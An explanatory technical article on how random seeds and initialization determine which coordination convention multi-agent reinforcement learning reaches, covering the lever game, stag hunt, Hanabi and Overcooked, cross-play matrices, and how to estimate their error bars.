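# How random seeds and network initialization decide which convention or equilibrium multi-agent training reaches

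## What a seed changes, and why it can decide how agents coordinate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, every agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment gives a numerical reward. An agent's policy, which in most current work is a neural network, turns its observations into probabilities over its next actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

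Multi-agent training uses random numbers throughout, and a random seed is the number that starts the generators. A run is one complete training of a team from one seed. Changing the seed tends to make a single learner's score somewhat better or worse, but when several agents learn together, it can also change which way of working together they learn. Agents from two runs may then fail to work with each other, even though the code, game and settings were identical.

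### Equilibria and conventions

A team's joint policy is the combination of all its agents' policies. It is usually trained by self-play, in which the agents practise with each other or a single policy practises with copies of itself. If self-play converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Many games have several such equilibria.

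In some games, it hardly matters which equilibrium training reaches. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, point out that in two-player zero-sum games such as Go, no opponent can exploit a fully converged strategy, whichever equilibrium it belongs to. Cooperative games have no such guarantee. In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, ten agents had to reach goals in a small grid world without getting in each other's way. Agents from separate runs learned to keep to opposite sides of the road. They earned high rewards among their training partners and lower ones among agents that kept to the other side. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem equilibrium selection and list it among the field's main challenges.

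Driving on the left is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate, and it works only if other drivers follow it too. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a cooking simulation in which two players fetch onions, fill a pot and serve soup. Self-play may train a cook to work with onions arriving from its right. If a partner brings them from the left, the cook may not react sensibly, because it never met that situation in training. The paper uses "convention" for any joint policy. It also uses a narrower term, the one that matters for seeds, which is "equilibrium convention", a joint policy where neither player could do better by changing only their own policy.

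Two teams can also behave differently and still share a convention. In another of Sarkar and colleagues' kitchen examples, two teams divide the work the same way but walk different routes, so players can swap teams without any loss. For this reason, *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines compatibility by return alone, counting two policies as compatible if they earn a high joint return when paired. Under this definition, a flexible agent can belong to several conventions because it can follow whichever one its partner uses.

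### What the seed fixes

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) listed the sources of randomness in training in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a single agent learning the Atari game Breakout, but multi-agent training has the same sources, and a seed can control four of them.

- Initial weights. Before training starts, the program draws the weights of the network at random. An untrained agent therefore already leans slightly towards some actions.
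- Sampled actions. A policy gives probabilities, and the generator picks the action that the agent actually takes.
- Starting states and chance events. The generator can decide where an episode begins and how the environment responds. In the Atari setting it determined how many do-nothing moves opened each game and, in one version, whether the game repeated the agent's previous action in place of the chosen one.
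- Data order. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from small random batches of it, so the generator decides which experiences the network learns from, and when.

Most programs set all four sources from one number. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source its own generator so they could vary one while holding the rest fixed. Varying even a single source had a substantial effect on the agent's performance. They explain that a small difference in early experience changes the policy, which then collects different experience, so the two runs drift apart. Training several learners together adds another feedback loop, because each agent's early actions are part of what its partners learn from. If one agent happens to go left a few times, going left becomes slightly more rewarding for the other, and when the other starts going left more often, the first is rewarded for going left again.

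Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors carry out some operations in an order that varies between runs, which changes how the results are rounded. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that this variation can't be seeded, only switched off, which slowed the software library tested there by about 15%. The differences are tiny (0.003% of the output in one test of a single operation), but they can start a cascade of larger ones. Nagarajan and colleagues also got different learning curves when they ran the same deterministic program on two computers. Publishing a seed therefore doesn't ensure that someone else will reproduce the convention that the run reached.

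### The lever game

The standard example is a game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1.0, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0. This is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by switching alone, and no joint policy scores higher. Nothing in the game distinguishes these nine levers from one another, so chance determines which one the agents settle on, a process called symmetry-breaking. Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game from 30 seeds and computed the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) exactly, without estimating it from sampled play. The seed therefore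 changed only the initial policy, which was enough to break the symmetry.

If the starting policies favour no particular lever, each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine 1.0 levers. Two players from different runs therefore choose the same lever with probability 1/9, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.11. In the experiment, the self-play agents scored 1.0 with their own partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. By choosing the 0.9 lever, they would have scored 0.9 with any partner who reasoned the same way, because it is the only lever that strangers can single out from the description of the game. Hu and colleagues turned this observation into a training method, Other-Play. Ordinary self-play maximizes the payoff with the training partner, so it gives agents no incentive to choose the 0.9 lever.

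### Self-play score, cross-play score and outcome distribution

Three quantities describe the situation in general. Write $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ for the expected return when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The self-play score of run $i$ is $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2)$, the return of agents that play with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score of two different runs is the return of mixed teams, averaged over the two ways of seating them:

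$$XP(i,j) = \frac{J_{ij} + J_{ji}}{2}, \qquad \text{where } J_{ij} = J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

The averaging matters in games where the two seats have different jobs. With $S$ runs, the scores for all pairings form an $S \times S$ table. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the average cross-play score. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) computes both averages this way and subtracts the second from the first to get the self-play to cross-play gap. In the lever game the gap is $1 - 1/9$, or about 0.89. A gap near zero means that agents do about as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own.

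The outcome distribution is the probability that a new run ends in each possible equilibrium or convention. If convention $k$ has probability $p_k$, two independent runs share a convention with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. For nine equally likely levers, this is $9 \times (1/9)^2 = 1/9$, as before. If nine runs in ten instead ended on the same one of those levers, two runs would match at least 81% of the time. How often separate runs disagree therefore depends on how likely each convention is, not just on how many are available.

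In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of neural-network agents to navigate to the same one of four equally good landmarks, spaced evenly on a circle. The team received a reward of 2 when both agents converged on the same landmark. The researchers trained five groups of four policies, each from its own seed, paired every policy with a copy of itself, and recorded where the pair met over 20 episodes. Seven of the twenty policies met most often at West, six at South, four at East and three at North. Thirteen went to the same landmark in every episode. Of the 190 possible pairs of different policies, 45 (about 24%) share a most frequent landmark, close to the quarter that an even split would give.

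Teiletche and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a few conventions. They stress that a group of four policies covers only 2.8 landmarks on average and that all four policies in one group went West. Chance alone accounts for most of this, since four independent, uniform draws from four landmarks cover $4 \times (1 - (3/4)^4) \approx 2.7$ of them on average. The data are consistent with each seed leading to a landmark more or less at random, and twenty runs are too few to show a mild preference for West.

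### When the score shows the difference and when it does not

Spread in scores across seeds is the usual warning sign that runs differ, but in the lever game, a researcher who averages self-play scores over 30 seeds gets 1.0 with no spread. In other games, the best known of which is the stag hunt, scores do vary across seeds.

Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them. A hare is worth less, but either hunter can catch one alone. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, because neither hunter gains by switching alone, but the stag equilibrium is better for both. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) set the payoffs at 4 each for hunting the stag together and 1 each for both hunting hares. If only one hunts the stag, the other earns 3 and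 the stag hunter loses an amount that the researchers varied from 5 to 100. They trained agents on each version from ten seeds with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The runs rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew, because only a small set of starting policies (its basin of attraction) leads there.

In the stag hunt, the seed decides between equilibria with different payoffs, and the difference shows in the scores of individual runs. Each hunter scores 4 in a stag run and 1 in a hare run. One can try to fix this by training several times and keeping the best run. That doesn't help in the lever game, where thirty runs tie for the best score and most of them are incompatible with one another. When conventions have equal payoffs, the difference between them shows only when agents from separate runs play together.

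When agents with different conventions meet, they can be penalized as well as miss a reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe a small game with three actions. Both players earn 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. The two best conventions each score 2 in self-play and −2 against each other, so a large population split evenly between them averages 0. Players who always choose the third action score 1 with every partner, but ranking runs by self-play score would put them last.

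Real tasks can mix the two situations. *ConventionPlay* allows for some conventions to earn substantially more than others, so two runs may differ both in their scores and in which partners they can work with. The stag hunt also has this property, since a hunter from a stag run who meets one from a hare run receives the full penalty. In some tasks, however, seeds agree. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five seeds succeeded about as often with drivers from other runs as with their own. Whether seeds disagree has to be tested for each task, even for traffic, which may look like a textbook case of an arbitrary convention.

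### Runs that failed to learn

A low cross-play score can also mean that one of the agents is bad at the game. In a table of pairings, an incompetent agent's row looks much like that of an agent with a rare convention, but their self-play scores differ. An agent that earns a high return with its training partner and a low return with others has learned a different convention, whereas a low return with every partner, including its own, suggests that training failed.

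Wolski and colleagues applied this check before they measured coordination. They trained 176 policies for Yokai, a cooperative benchmark game, using 22 variants of the same program with eight seeds each. They then discarded every variant whose average self-play score fell below 5, which eliminated half of them. Because the filter used averages, it kept one variant in which three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies than the rest, so it is safer to inspect each run as well.

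In games like the stag hunt, a threshold of this kind would discard agents that hunt hares along with agents that learned nothing, because hare hunters score low even though they have learned an equilibrium. A finer test, based on the definition of equilibrium, is to freeze one agent and train its partner further. If the partner's return rises, the pair had not reached an equilibrium. A pair of hare hunters passes this test because neither can improve alone.

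The two explanations are easy to confuse in the Overcooked runs of Teiletche and colleagues. The researchers recorded which steps of making soup twenty self-play policies performed, and took the narrow range of steps as evidence that the runs had collapsed onto a few conventions. But serving, the last step, made up 0% of the recorded actions for all twenty policies, and starting the pot made up 0% for eight of them. Agents in this version of the game receive a reward for each subtask, so a team can collect points without delivering a soup. Much of the variation between these seeds looks like a difference in how far each team got with the task, which a cross-play score alone would not reveal.

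## Testing whether two runs learned the same convention

To test whether two runs learned the same convention, researchers let agents from different runs play together, then compare their scores with what the same agents earn with their training partners.

1. Train several runs that differ only in the seed.
2. Set aside the runs that failed to learn, judging by their self-play scores or, in games like the stag hunt, by the test of freezing one agent and training its partner further.
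3. Pair the agents across runs in every role, which means both seatings in a two-player game.
4. Play many games with each pairing and enter the average return in a table, the cross-play matrix. Its rows give the run that supplies the first player, and its columns give the run that supplies the second.
5. Compare the diagonal, which holds the self-play scores, with the other entries.

Playing the games takes little time compared with training. Forkel and colleagues needed about a quarter of a second to play 5,000 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, but more than 40 hours to train one two-player team. They scored their agents twice, once letting them sample actions from their policies and once making them always take the most probable action. The two sets of scores can differ widely, so researchers who publish a matrix should state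 which set it contains.

Written out for $S$ runs, the average self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2).$$

The gap between them is measured in the game's own points. To compare games with different scales, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the gap by the self-play score. They write $\bar{D}$ for the mean of the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ for the mean of the other entries, and call the result the average proportional loss:

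$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

On one small map of a laser tag game, agents earned an average reward of 30.44 when paired with the agents they had trained with ($\bar{D}$) and 20.03 when paired with agents from other seeds ($\bar{O}$), a drop of 34.2%.

With more than two players, the table becomes an array with one dimension per player. Five runs of a four-player game give $5^4 = 625$ possible teams, and only five of these consist entirely of players trained together. Lanctot and colleagues suggest sampling some of the mixed teams when there are too many to play. If the players have different roles, they recommend reporting a separate loss for each player, because miscoordination may hurt one player more than another and there is no obvious way to combine the losses.

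### A worked example

Forkel and colleagues use a small signalling game that shows why the roles matter. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can send Bob the signal "on" or "off" for free, show him the pet for a 3-point penalty, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob then either guesses the pet or declines to guess and takes 1 point. If he guesses, the team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

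Suppose that four training runs end as follows. In runs 1 and 2, Alice signals "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, and Bob guesses accordingly. In run 3, the signals have the opposite meanings. In run 4, Alice always pays to show the pet, and Bob would decline to guess if he received only a signal. Suppose also that every Bob names the right pet when he sees it. The cross-play matrix is then:

| | Bob from run 1 | Bob from run 2 | Bob from run 3 | Bob from run 4 |
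|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice from run 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Alice from run 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Alice from run 3 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice from run 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The diagonal entries sum to 37, so the average self-play score is 9.25. The other twelve entries sum to 4, so the average cross-play score is 0.33 and the gap is 8.92. The proportional loss is 8.92/9.25, or 96%. Adding a constant to every score changes this percentage, even though it leaves the gap and the agents' incentives the same. Adding 10 points, for example, would reduce the loss to 8.92/19.25, or 46%. Lanctot and colleagues state the simple formula for games without negative rewards, and even in those games it is safer to report the gap as well.

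One simple rule is that two runs share a convention if their mixed teams, in both seatings, score about as well as their own teams. Runs 1 and 2 pass, since all four of their entries are 10. Runs 3 and 4 each form their own group. Run 4's Alice scores 7 with any Bob, because showing him the pet requires no agreement about signals, but its Bob scores only 1 with an Alice from another run. Averaging the two seatings gives 4 for each pairing with run 4, which hides this difference between its players.

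### Grouping many runs

Sorting runs by eye becomes unreliable with dozens of runs and noisy scores, so it helps to define the groups. *ConventionPlay* defines a system of conventions as a collection of sets of policies, $\mathcal{C} = \{C_1, \dots, C_q\}$, that together cover the policy space $\Pi$. The sets may overlap to allow for adaptive agents. The paper compares conventions to languages, where English and French speakers belong to different sets and a bilingual speaker belongs to both.

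Because conventions can overlap, compatibility is not transitive. A bilingual agent can talk to both an English speaker and a French speaker, even though those two cannot talk to each other. A procedure that puts any two compatible runs in the same group would therefore merge English and French as soon as one bilingual agent joined the population.

*ConventionPlay* offers two ways of finding groups in a cross-play matrix $X$. The first, spectral clustering, groups policies with similar rows, where each row lists how well a policy does with every partner. In the example above, runs 1 and 2 have identical rows. The method works only on competent agents, because two agents that score zero with everyone also have identical rows and would be grouped as if they shared a convention.

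The second method approximates the matrix as a product, $X \approx ZWZ^\top$. Each row of $Z$ contains weights between 0 and 1 for how strongly a policy belongs to each convention, and the diagonal matrix $W$ contains the return players get when both follow the same convention, with one entry per convention. This assumes that any two followers of a convention are compatible, which is false in tasks where the players must take different roles and the environment gives no cue about who takes which.

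Both methods require the researcher to choose the number of conventions in advance, although standard diagnostics can guide the choice. Both also end by assigning each policy to a single group, even though the definition allows groups to overlap. The weights in $Z$ keep some of that overlap, and a policy with substantial weight on two conventions may be adaptive.

Indirect evidence suggests that the groups are useful. In a matrix game where some conventions were much more common than others among the trained agents, *ConventionPlay* used the groups to give each convention equal weight in a new agent's training. The new agent's normalized return with a balanced set of test partners rose by up to 40%. The paper tested only tasks with few conventions and leaves open whether the methods would work with many overlapping ones.

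### How precise the average is

Researchers often compute the error bar on the average cross-play score by treating every off-diagonal entry as a separate observation. But these entries are not independent, because each run appears in many of them. Eight runs give 56 entries, and a run with an unusual convention lowers all 14 in which it appears.

Forkel and colleagues point out that the average itself is unbiased but that the usual estimate of its variance is not, because the entries are not independent. The size of the error follows from counting pairs. Let $v$ be the variance of the cross-play score of a random pair of runs, averaged over both seatings, and let $c$ be the covariance between the scores of two pairs that have one run in common. There are $S(S-1)/2$ pairs, and each shares a run with $2(S-2)$ others, so

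$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\overline{XP}\right) = \frac{v + 2(S-2)\,c}{S(S-1)/2}.$$

The usual calculation leaves out the term with $c$. With eight runs, each pair shares a run with 12 others. If the scores of such pairs have a correlation of 0.25, the true variance is $1 + 12 \times 0.25 = 4$ times the value computed from $v$ alone, and the standard error is twice as large. Counting the two seatings as separate observations understates the error further, because in many games they give nearly the same score.

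The covariance $c$ is zero in the lever game with nine equally likely conventions. Every run has the same 1/9 chance of matching a partner from another run, so its result with one partner doesn't help predict its result with another. The covariance becomes large when some runs coordinate with partners from other runs much better than others do.

Forkel and colleagues' remedy is to use each run only once. A researcher trains $2m$ runs, divides them into $m$ separate pairs $(a_k, b_k)$, and computes

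$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} XP(a_k, b_k), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(XP(a_k, b_k) - \hat\mu\right)^2.$$

The standard error is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. These pairs are independent, but they require many runs. Eight runs give four pairs, and 28 independent pairs would take 56 runs. In a game with $n$ players, each independent observation uses up $n$ runs.

Forkel and colleagues did not always have enough computing time to use their own method. When they compared many training settings, they used 48 runs per setting in Overcooked, which gives 24 pairs, but only four in Hanabi, which gives two. For their main Hanabi results they used the usual formula, partly to match earlier work and partly because a five-player run took more than 100 hours. The error bars on those results are therefore probably too narrow.

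Without further training, a researcher can report the average over all pairs and take the standard error from the average over separate pairs. The average over all pairs is never noisier than the average over separate pairs, so the error bar tends to be too wide, which is safer than too narrow. With only a few runs, however, the standard error is itself a rough estimate.

### What the scores leave out

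A strong agent can have low entries in the matrix if its partners use different conventions. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. Removing one agent raised the average cross-play score from 17.65 to 21.09 out of 25, which implies that this agent averaged only about 0.5 with the other eleven. Yet the twelve agents' self-play scores averaged 24.09 and varied so little that the removed agent must have been a good player with a convention that none of the others used.

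A high entry is ambiguous too. The runs may share a convention, or one of the agents may be adaptive and have gone along with its partner. The rest of the matrix can help distinguish these cases, because an adaptive agent scores well with members of two groups that score badly with each other. Adaptive agents can also fail with one another. In a simulated manufacturing task in *ConventionPlay*, agents from several existing training methods did badly with adaptive partners because each kept waiting for the other to commit to a plan. A pair can therefore score low even though neither agent is incompetent or tied to the wrong convention.

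Scores may also be high because the game requires no convention. Besides laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues tested a game of collecting apples and a game in which two agents walk to their destinations. In both, the agents lost less than 3% of their reward when paired with agents from other runs, which the researchers attribute to the tasks needing no coordination. The runs in such a game may have learned different behaviour even if every score in the matrix is high, because the differences may have little effect on reward.

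### Reading the convention from an agent's responses

The cross-play matrix shows which runs are compatible, but to identify their conventions, a researcher has to look at the agents' actions. One way is to record how often an agent takes each action immediately after each action by its partner. This gives a table of probabilities $P(a_t^i \mid a_{t-1}^j)$, where $a_{t-1}^j$ is the partner's last action and $a_t^i$ is the agent's response. In the pet game, Bob's response to "on" is "cat" in runs 1 and 2 and "dog" in run 3, which explains the scores of −10.

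Hu and colleagues made such tables for Hanabi. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. For each training method, they took the agent with the highest cross-play score and the partner it scored worst with, had each agent play 1,000 games in self-play, and tabulated the responses to every hint. With ordinary self-play training, the two agents gave a hint of the fifth colour different meanings, both unrelated to the colour. One agent used it to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the other took it as an instruction to play its second card.

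The tables also showed a weakness in Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to prevent such arbitrary choices. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours during training so that agents cannot give a particular colour a private meaning. One agent trained this way still used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". Shuffling the colours could not prevent this convention because the convention treats them all alike.

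Hu and colleagues present the tables as a rough guide to an agent's conventions. A table averages over all the situations in which an action occurred, so it can miss a convention that depends on the state of the game or on earlier moves. It also covers only situations that arise in self-play. In run 4 of the pet game, Alice never sends a signal, so a self-play table would have no entry for Bob's response to "on", even though that response decides his score with a stranger. The researcher has to send Bob "on" deliberately to see how he responds.

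Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, reduce the comparison to one number. An agent plays with a new partner, and at each of the new partner's decisions the researchers check whether the agent's old training partner would have chosen the same action. The similarity is the fraction of decisions on which the two partners agree:

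$$S_\pi(\pi_o, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, \pi_o)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_o(\tau) = \pi_p(\tau)\}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi_o$ the new partner, $\pi_p$ the training partner, and $\tau$ the history of observations and actions before each decision.

Yu and colleagues trained 30 Hanabi agents, ten seeds for each of three algorithms, and tested all 900 pairings over 10,000 games each. Similarity between two agents correlated with their cross-play score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the algorithm. These correlations include each agent's pairing with itself, where similarity is 1 by definition, and all the pairings draw on the same 30 agents. Even so, the results support the view that agents fail with unfamiliar partners because those partners act differently from the ones they trained with.

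Similarity can't replace the cross-play score. The Overcooked teams that share a convention but walk different routes would disagree on many individual actions, while a single disagreement about the meaning of a signal can ruin a game. The two measures work best together because each helps explain the other. A low cross-play score despite high similarity suggests that the runs disagree on a few decisive actions. If the score is high but similarity is low, that suggests either that the differences don't matter or that an agent is adapting.

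### Whether seeds can stand in for implementations

Zero-shot coordination aims for agents to cooperate even if separate teams of engineers built them after agreeing only on the training method. Researchers often test for this with cross-play between seeds, which is an easier test because all the runs use the same code, while separate teams would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of whether cross-play between seeds is a sound substitute for cross-play between separately written programs.

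The researchers trained agents for the cooperative game Yokai with Other-Play on top of independent PPO, in which each agent learns with its own copy of the PPO algorithm. They began with three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients, which weight the bonus for choosing actions at random. The two networks with a memory of earlier observations did much better than the one without. The researchers then varied details that published descriptions often leave out, including the learning-rate schedule, the number of hidden layers, the discount on later rewards, the limits on update size and the method of drawing initial weights. This gave 22 implementations, each run with eight seeds. Eleven of the implementations passed the self-play filter.

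For two implementations $k$ and $m$, the cross-implementation score is the average over all pairings of a run from one with a run from the other:

$$XIXP(k,m) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} XP(k_i, m_j).$$

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.8892 | 4.6109 to 5.1675 |
| Different implementations | 4.8487 | 4.7548 to 4.9427 |

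The averages differ by 0.04 points, or less than 1%. Wolski and colleagues conclude that pairing seeds is a reasonable substitute for pairing implementations, at least for Other-Play. The data rule out a large difference but not a modest one. If we treat the two intervals as independent, the true difference is roughly between −0.25 and 0.33 points, where the upper end would be a loss of nearly 7%.

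To estimate the intervals, the researchers paired each seed only once per implementation, as Forkel and colleagues did. Each run is still paired with one run from each of the ten other implementations, so these pairings are not fully independent, and the interval for pairings between different implementations is probably somewhat too narrow.

Wolski and colleagues also observed that cross-play scores tended to be multimodal, clustering around several values instead of one. The average of such scores may not match the score of any actual pair of agents, just as the average of 0.11 in the lever game comes from pairs that score either 1 or 0. Finding every cluster requires enough seeds, but the researchers stopped at eight per implementation because a single run took up to nine hours on one graphics processor.

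Each seed appears as often as any other, whether every seed plays every other or the seeds are split into separate pairs. Wolski and colleagues warn that the first scheme would put the three weak seeds in one of the remaining implementations into a disproportionate number of pairings. However, three weak seeds out of eight are involved in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, or 64%, and the same share is expected among four separate pairs. Using separate pairs improves the error bar without reducing the weight of weak seeds in the average.

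The study covers one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and leaves open whether the result holds for others. The implementations were also variants made by a single research group. The test therefore did not cover the possibility that independent teams might misread the method's description or disagree about which features of the game are interchangeable, which is information Other-Play requires in advance.

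Scores between seeds of one algorithm can overestimate or underestimate how well its agents will do with partners trained by a different algorithm. Hu and colleagues argue that if runs of one method fail with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with agents from a different process. In Hanabi, however, one of the three algorithms that Yu and colleagues tested produced agents that averaged 7.7 points with partners from other seeds and 10.0 with partners trained by the other two algorithms.

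## Where seeds disagree and where they do not

When agents play with partners trained from another seed, they lose almost none of their score in some games and nearly all of it in others. Some experiments changed only the seed, while others also changed the network design or the learning algorithm.

### Laser tag, gathering and pathfinding

In an early comparison of several games, Lanctot and colleagues changed only the seed between runs. Two agents, each with its own network, learned independently in a small grid world. Each agent could see 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and could turn, step or fire a beam of light. In laser tag, an agent earned a point by hitting the other twice, which also sent the other back to a starting position. In gathering, agents earned a point for each apple they collected. In pathfinding, both earned a point when both had reached their destinations.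 Each pairing played 100 episodes.

| Game | Agents trained together | Agents from different seeds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The loss for the middle map is the published figure. The two averages beside it give 60.7%, but the difference doesn't affect the pattern. Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with a second learning algorithm, so the result is probably not specific to the first.

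Each score is the sum of both agents' rewards. In laser tag the agents are opponents, so a lower score means that agents that hadn't trained together tagged each other less often, which is not a failure of cooperation in the usual sense. Lanctot and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, meaning that each policy suits the habits of the agent it trained with. For example, a laser tag agent might have learned where its training partner tends to go, and then look for a new opponent in the wrong places. The experiment shows that agents depended heavily on their training partners, but not that they had learned conflicting conventions.

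### Hanabi with mixed network designs

Some of the largest losses come from Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained two-player agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. They also trained versions with Other-Play, with an auxiliary task (AUX) in which the network predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown, and with both. For each of the four methods, they trained twelve agents and paired them all with one another.

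| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The drop from 23.97 to 2.52 may not be due to the seed alone. The twelve agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so only 12 of the 66 possible pairs share a design. The other 54 differ in both design and seed.

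The published average still puts an upper bound on the average score of the 12 same-design pairs. Hanabi scores can't be negative, so their average would be highest if the other 54 pairs all scored zero, which would make it $66 \times 2.52 / 12 \approx 13.9$ points. Changing the seed alone therefore lowered SAD agents' scores by at least 10 points on average, and probably by much more.

The last column shows that low averages can have different causes. Removing the worst SAD agent barely raises the average, because hardly any two of these agents could work together. Removing the worst agent trained with Other-Play alone raises that group's average by 3 points, because this agent had its own convention while the rest were at least partly compatible. The same was true of the SAD + AUX agents.

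Network design also affected how well Other-Play agents from different seeds cooperated. Agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues observed that as the networks became more complicated, agents began to develop different strategies and cross-play scores fell.

In another result, only the seed differed. A self-play agent from earlier work scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents from other seeds. This agent had been chosen for its cross-play score, so an agent from a typical seed would probably have lost more than 3 points.

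### Hanabi with only the seed changed

Forkel and colleagues isolate the effect of the seed better in their low-entropy runs, because those with the same number of players differed only in the seed. They trained teams with independent PPO and an entropy coefficient of only 0.01. In testing, agents always took their most probable action.

| Players | Runs | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
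| 2 | 4 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 37% |
| 3 | 4 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 86% |
| 4 | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 99% |
| 5 | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 99% |

Teams played almost perfectly with their own members, and their self-play scores hardly varied between seeds.

Part of the decline with more players is to be expected, because of how Forkel and colleagues define cross-play. Each player in a mixed team comes from a different run, so a two-player team needs two runs to agree and a five-player team needs five. Suppose that a mixed team earns the full self-play score if all its players share a convention and nothing otherwise. The two-player result would then mean that two runs share a convention with probability $15.45/24.51 \approx 0.63$. For $n$ players from separate runs, the chance that all of them share a convention is

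$$\sum_k p_k^n \;\ge\; \left(\sum_k p_k^2\right)^{n-1},$$

where $p_k$ is again the probability of convention $k$. If the outcome distribution were the same in the larger games, mixed teams would average at least 9.8 points with three players, 6.2 with four and 3.8 with five. The actual scores are far lower. Either runs of the larger games spread over more conventions, or a partial disagreement does more damage there. Hints might explain the first possibility, since a player with several partners can also give a private meaning to the choice of whom to hint.

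These figures come from few runs. The four-player game had four runs, which can be seated in 24 ways but form only one combination of four different runs. The five-player game likewise had only one combination of five. Each of these cross-play scores is therefore a single independent observation, and its small published standard error (0.02 or less) is a poor guide to how another set of seeds would score. The two-player score is also uncertain, and its published standard error of 1.89 is probably too small. Still, if runs normally agreed, only a very unusual set of seeds would produce a gap of 24 points.

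How much seeds disagree depends on the training method as well as the game. In two-player Hanabi, cross-play scores averaged 15.45 with independent PPO, 2.52 with SAD, and 7.7 with one of the algorithms that Yu and colleagues tested. The three studies differ in other ways too, but Forkel and colleagues changed the entropy coefficient within their own experiment, and raising it to 0.05 almost closed the two-player gap.

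### StarCraft and predator-prey

Seeds also disagree outside games like Hanabi, where players communicate through a narrow set of hints. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, found disagreement in five tasks about movement and fighting. In one, three predators chase a prey and earn a point whenever at least two of them touch it at once. The other four are StarCraft battles against units controlled by the game, such as five marines against six.

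Wang and colleagues trained teams with five learning algorithms, using several seeds for each. They then built mixed teams from two seeds of the same algorithm, in every possible split. A five-member team, for example, could have one member from the first seed and four from the second, or two and three. Across the five tasks, teams from a single seed generally scored higher than mixed teams. They present this comparison as a chart, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact size.

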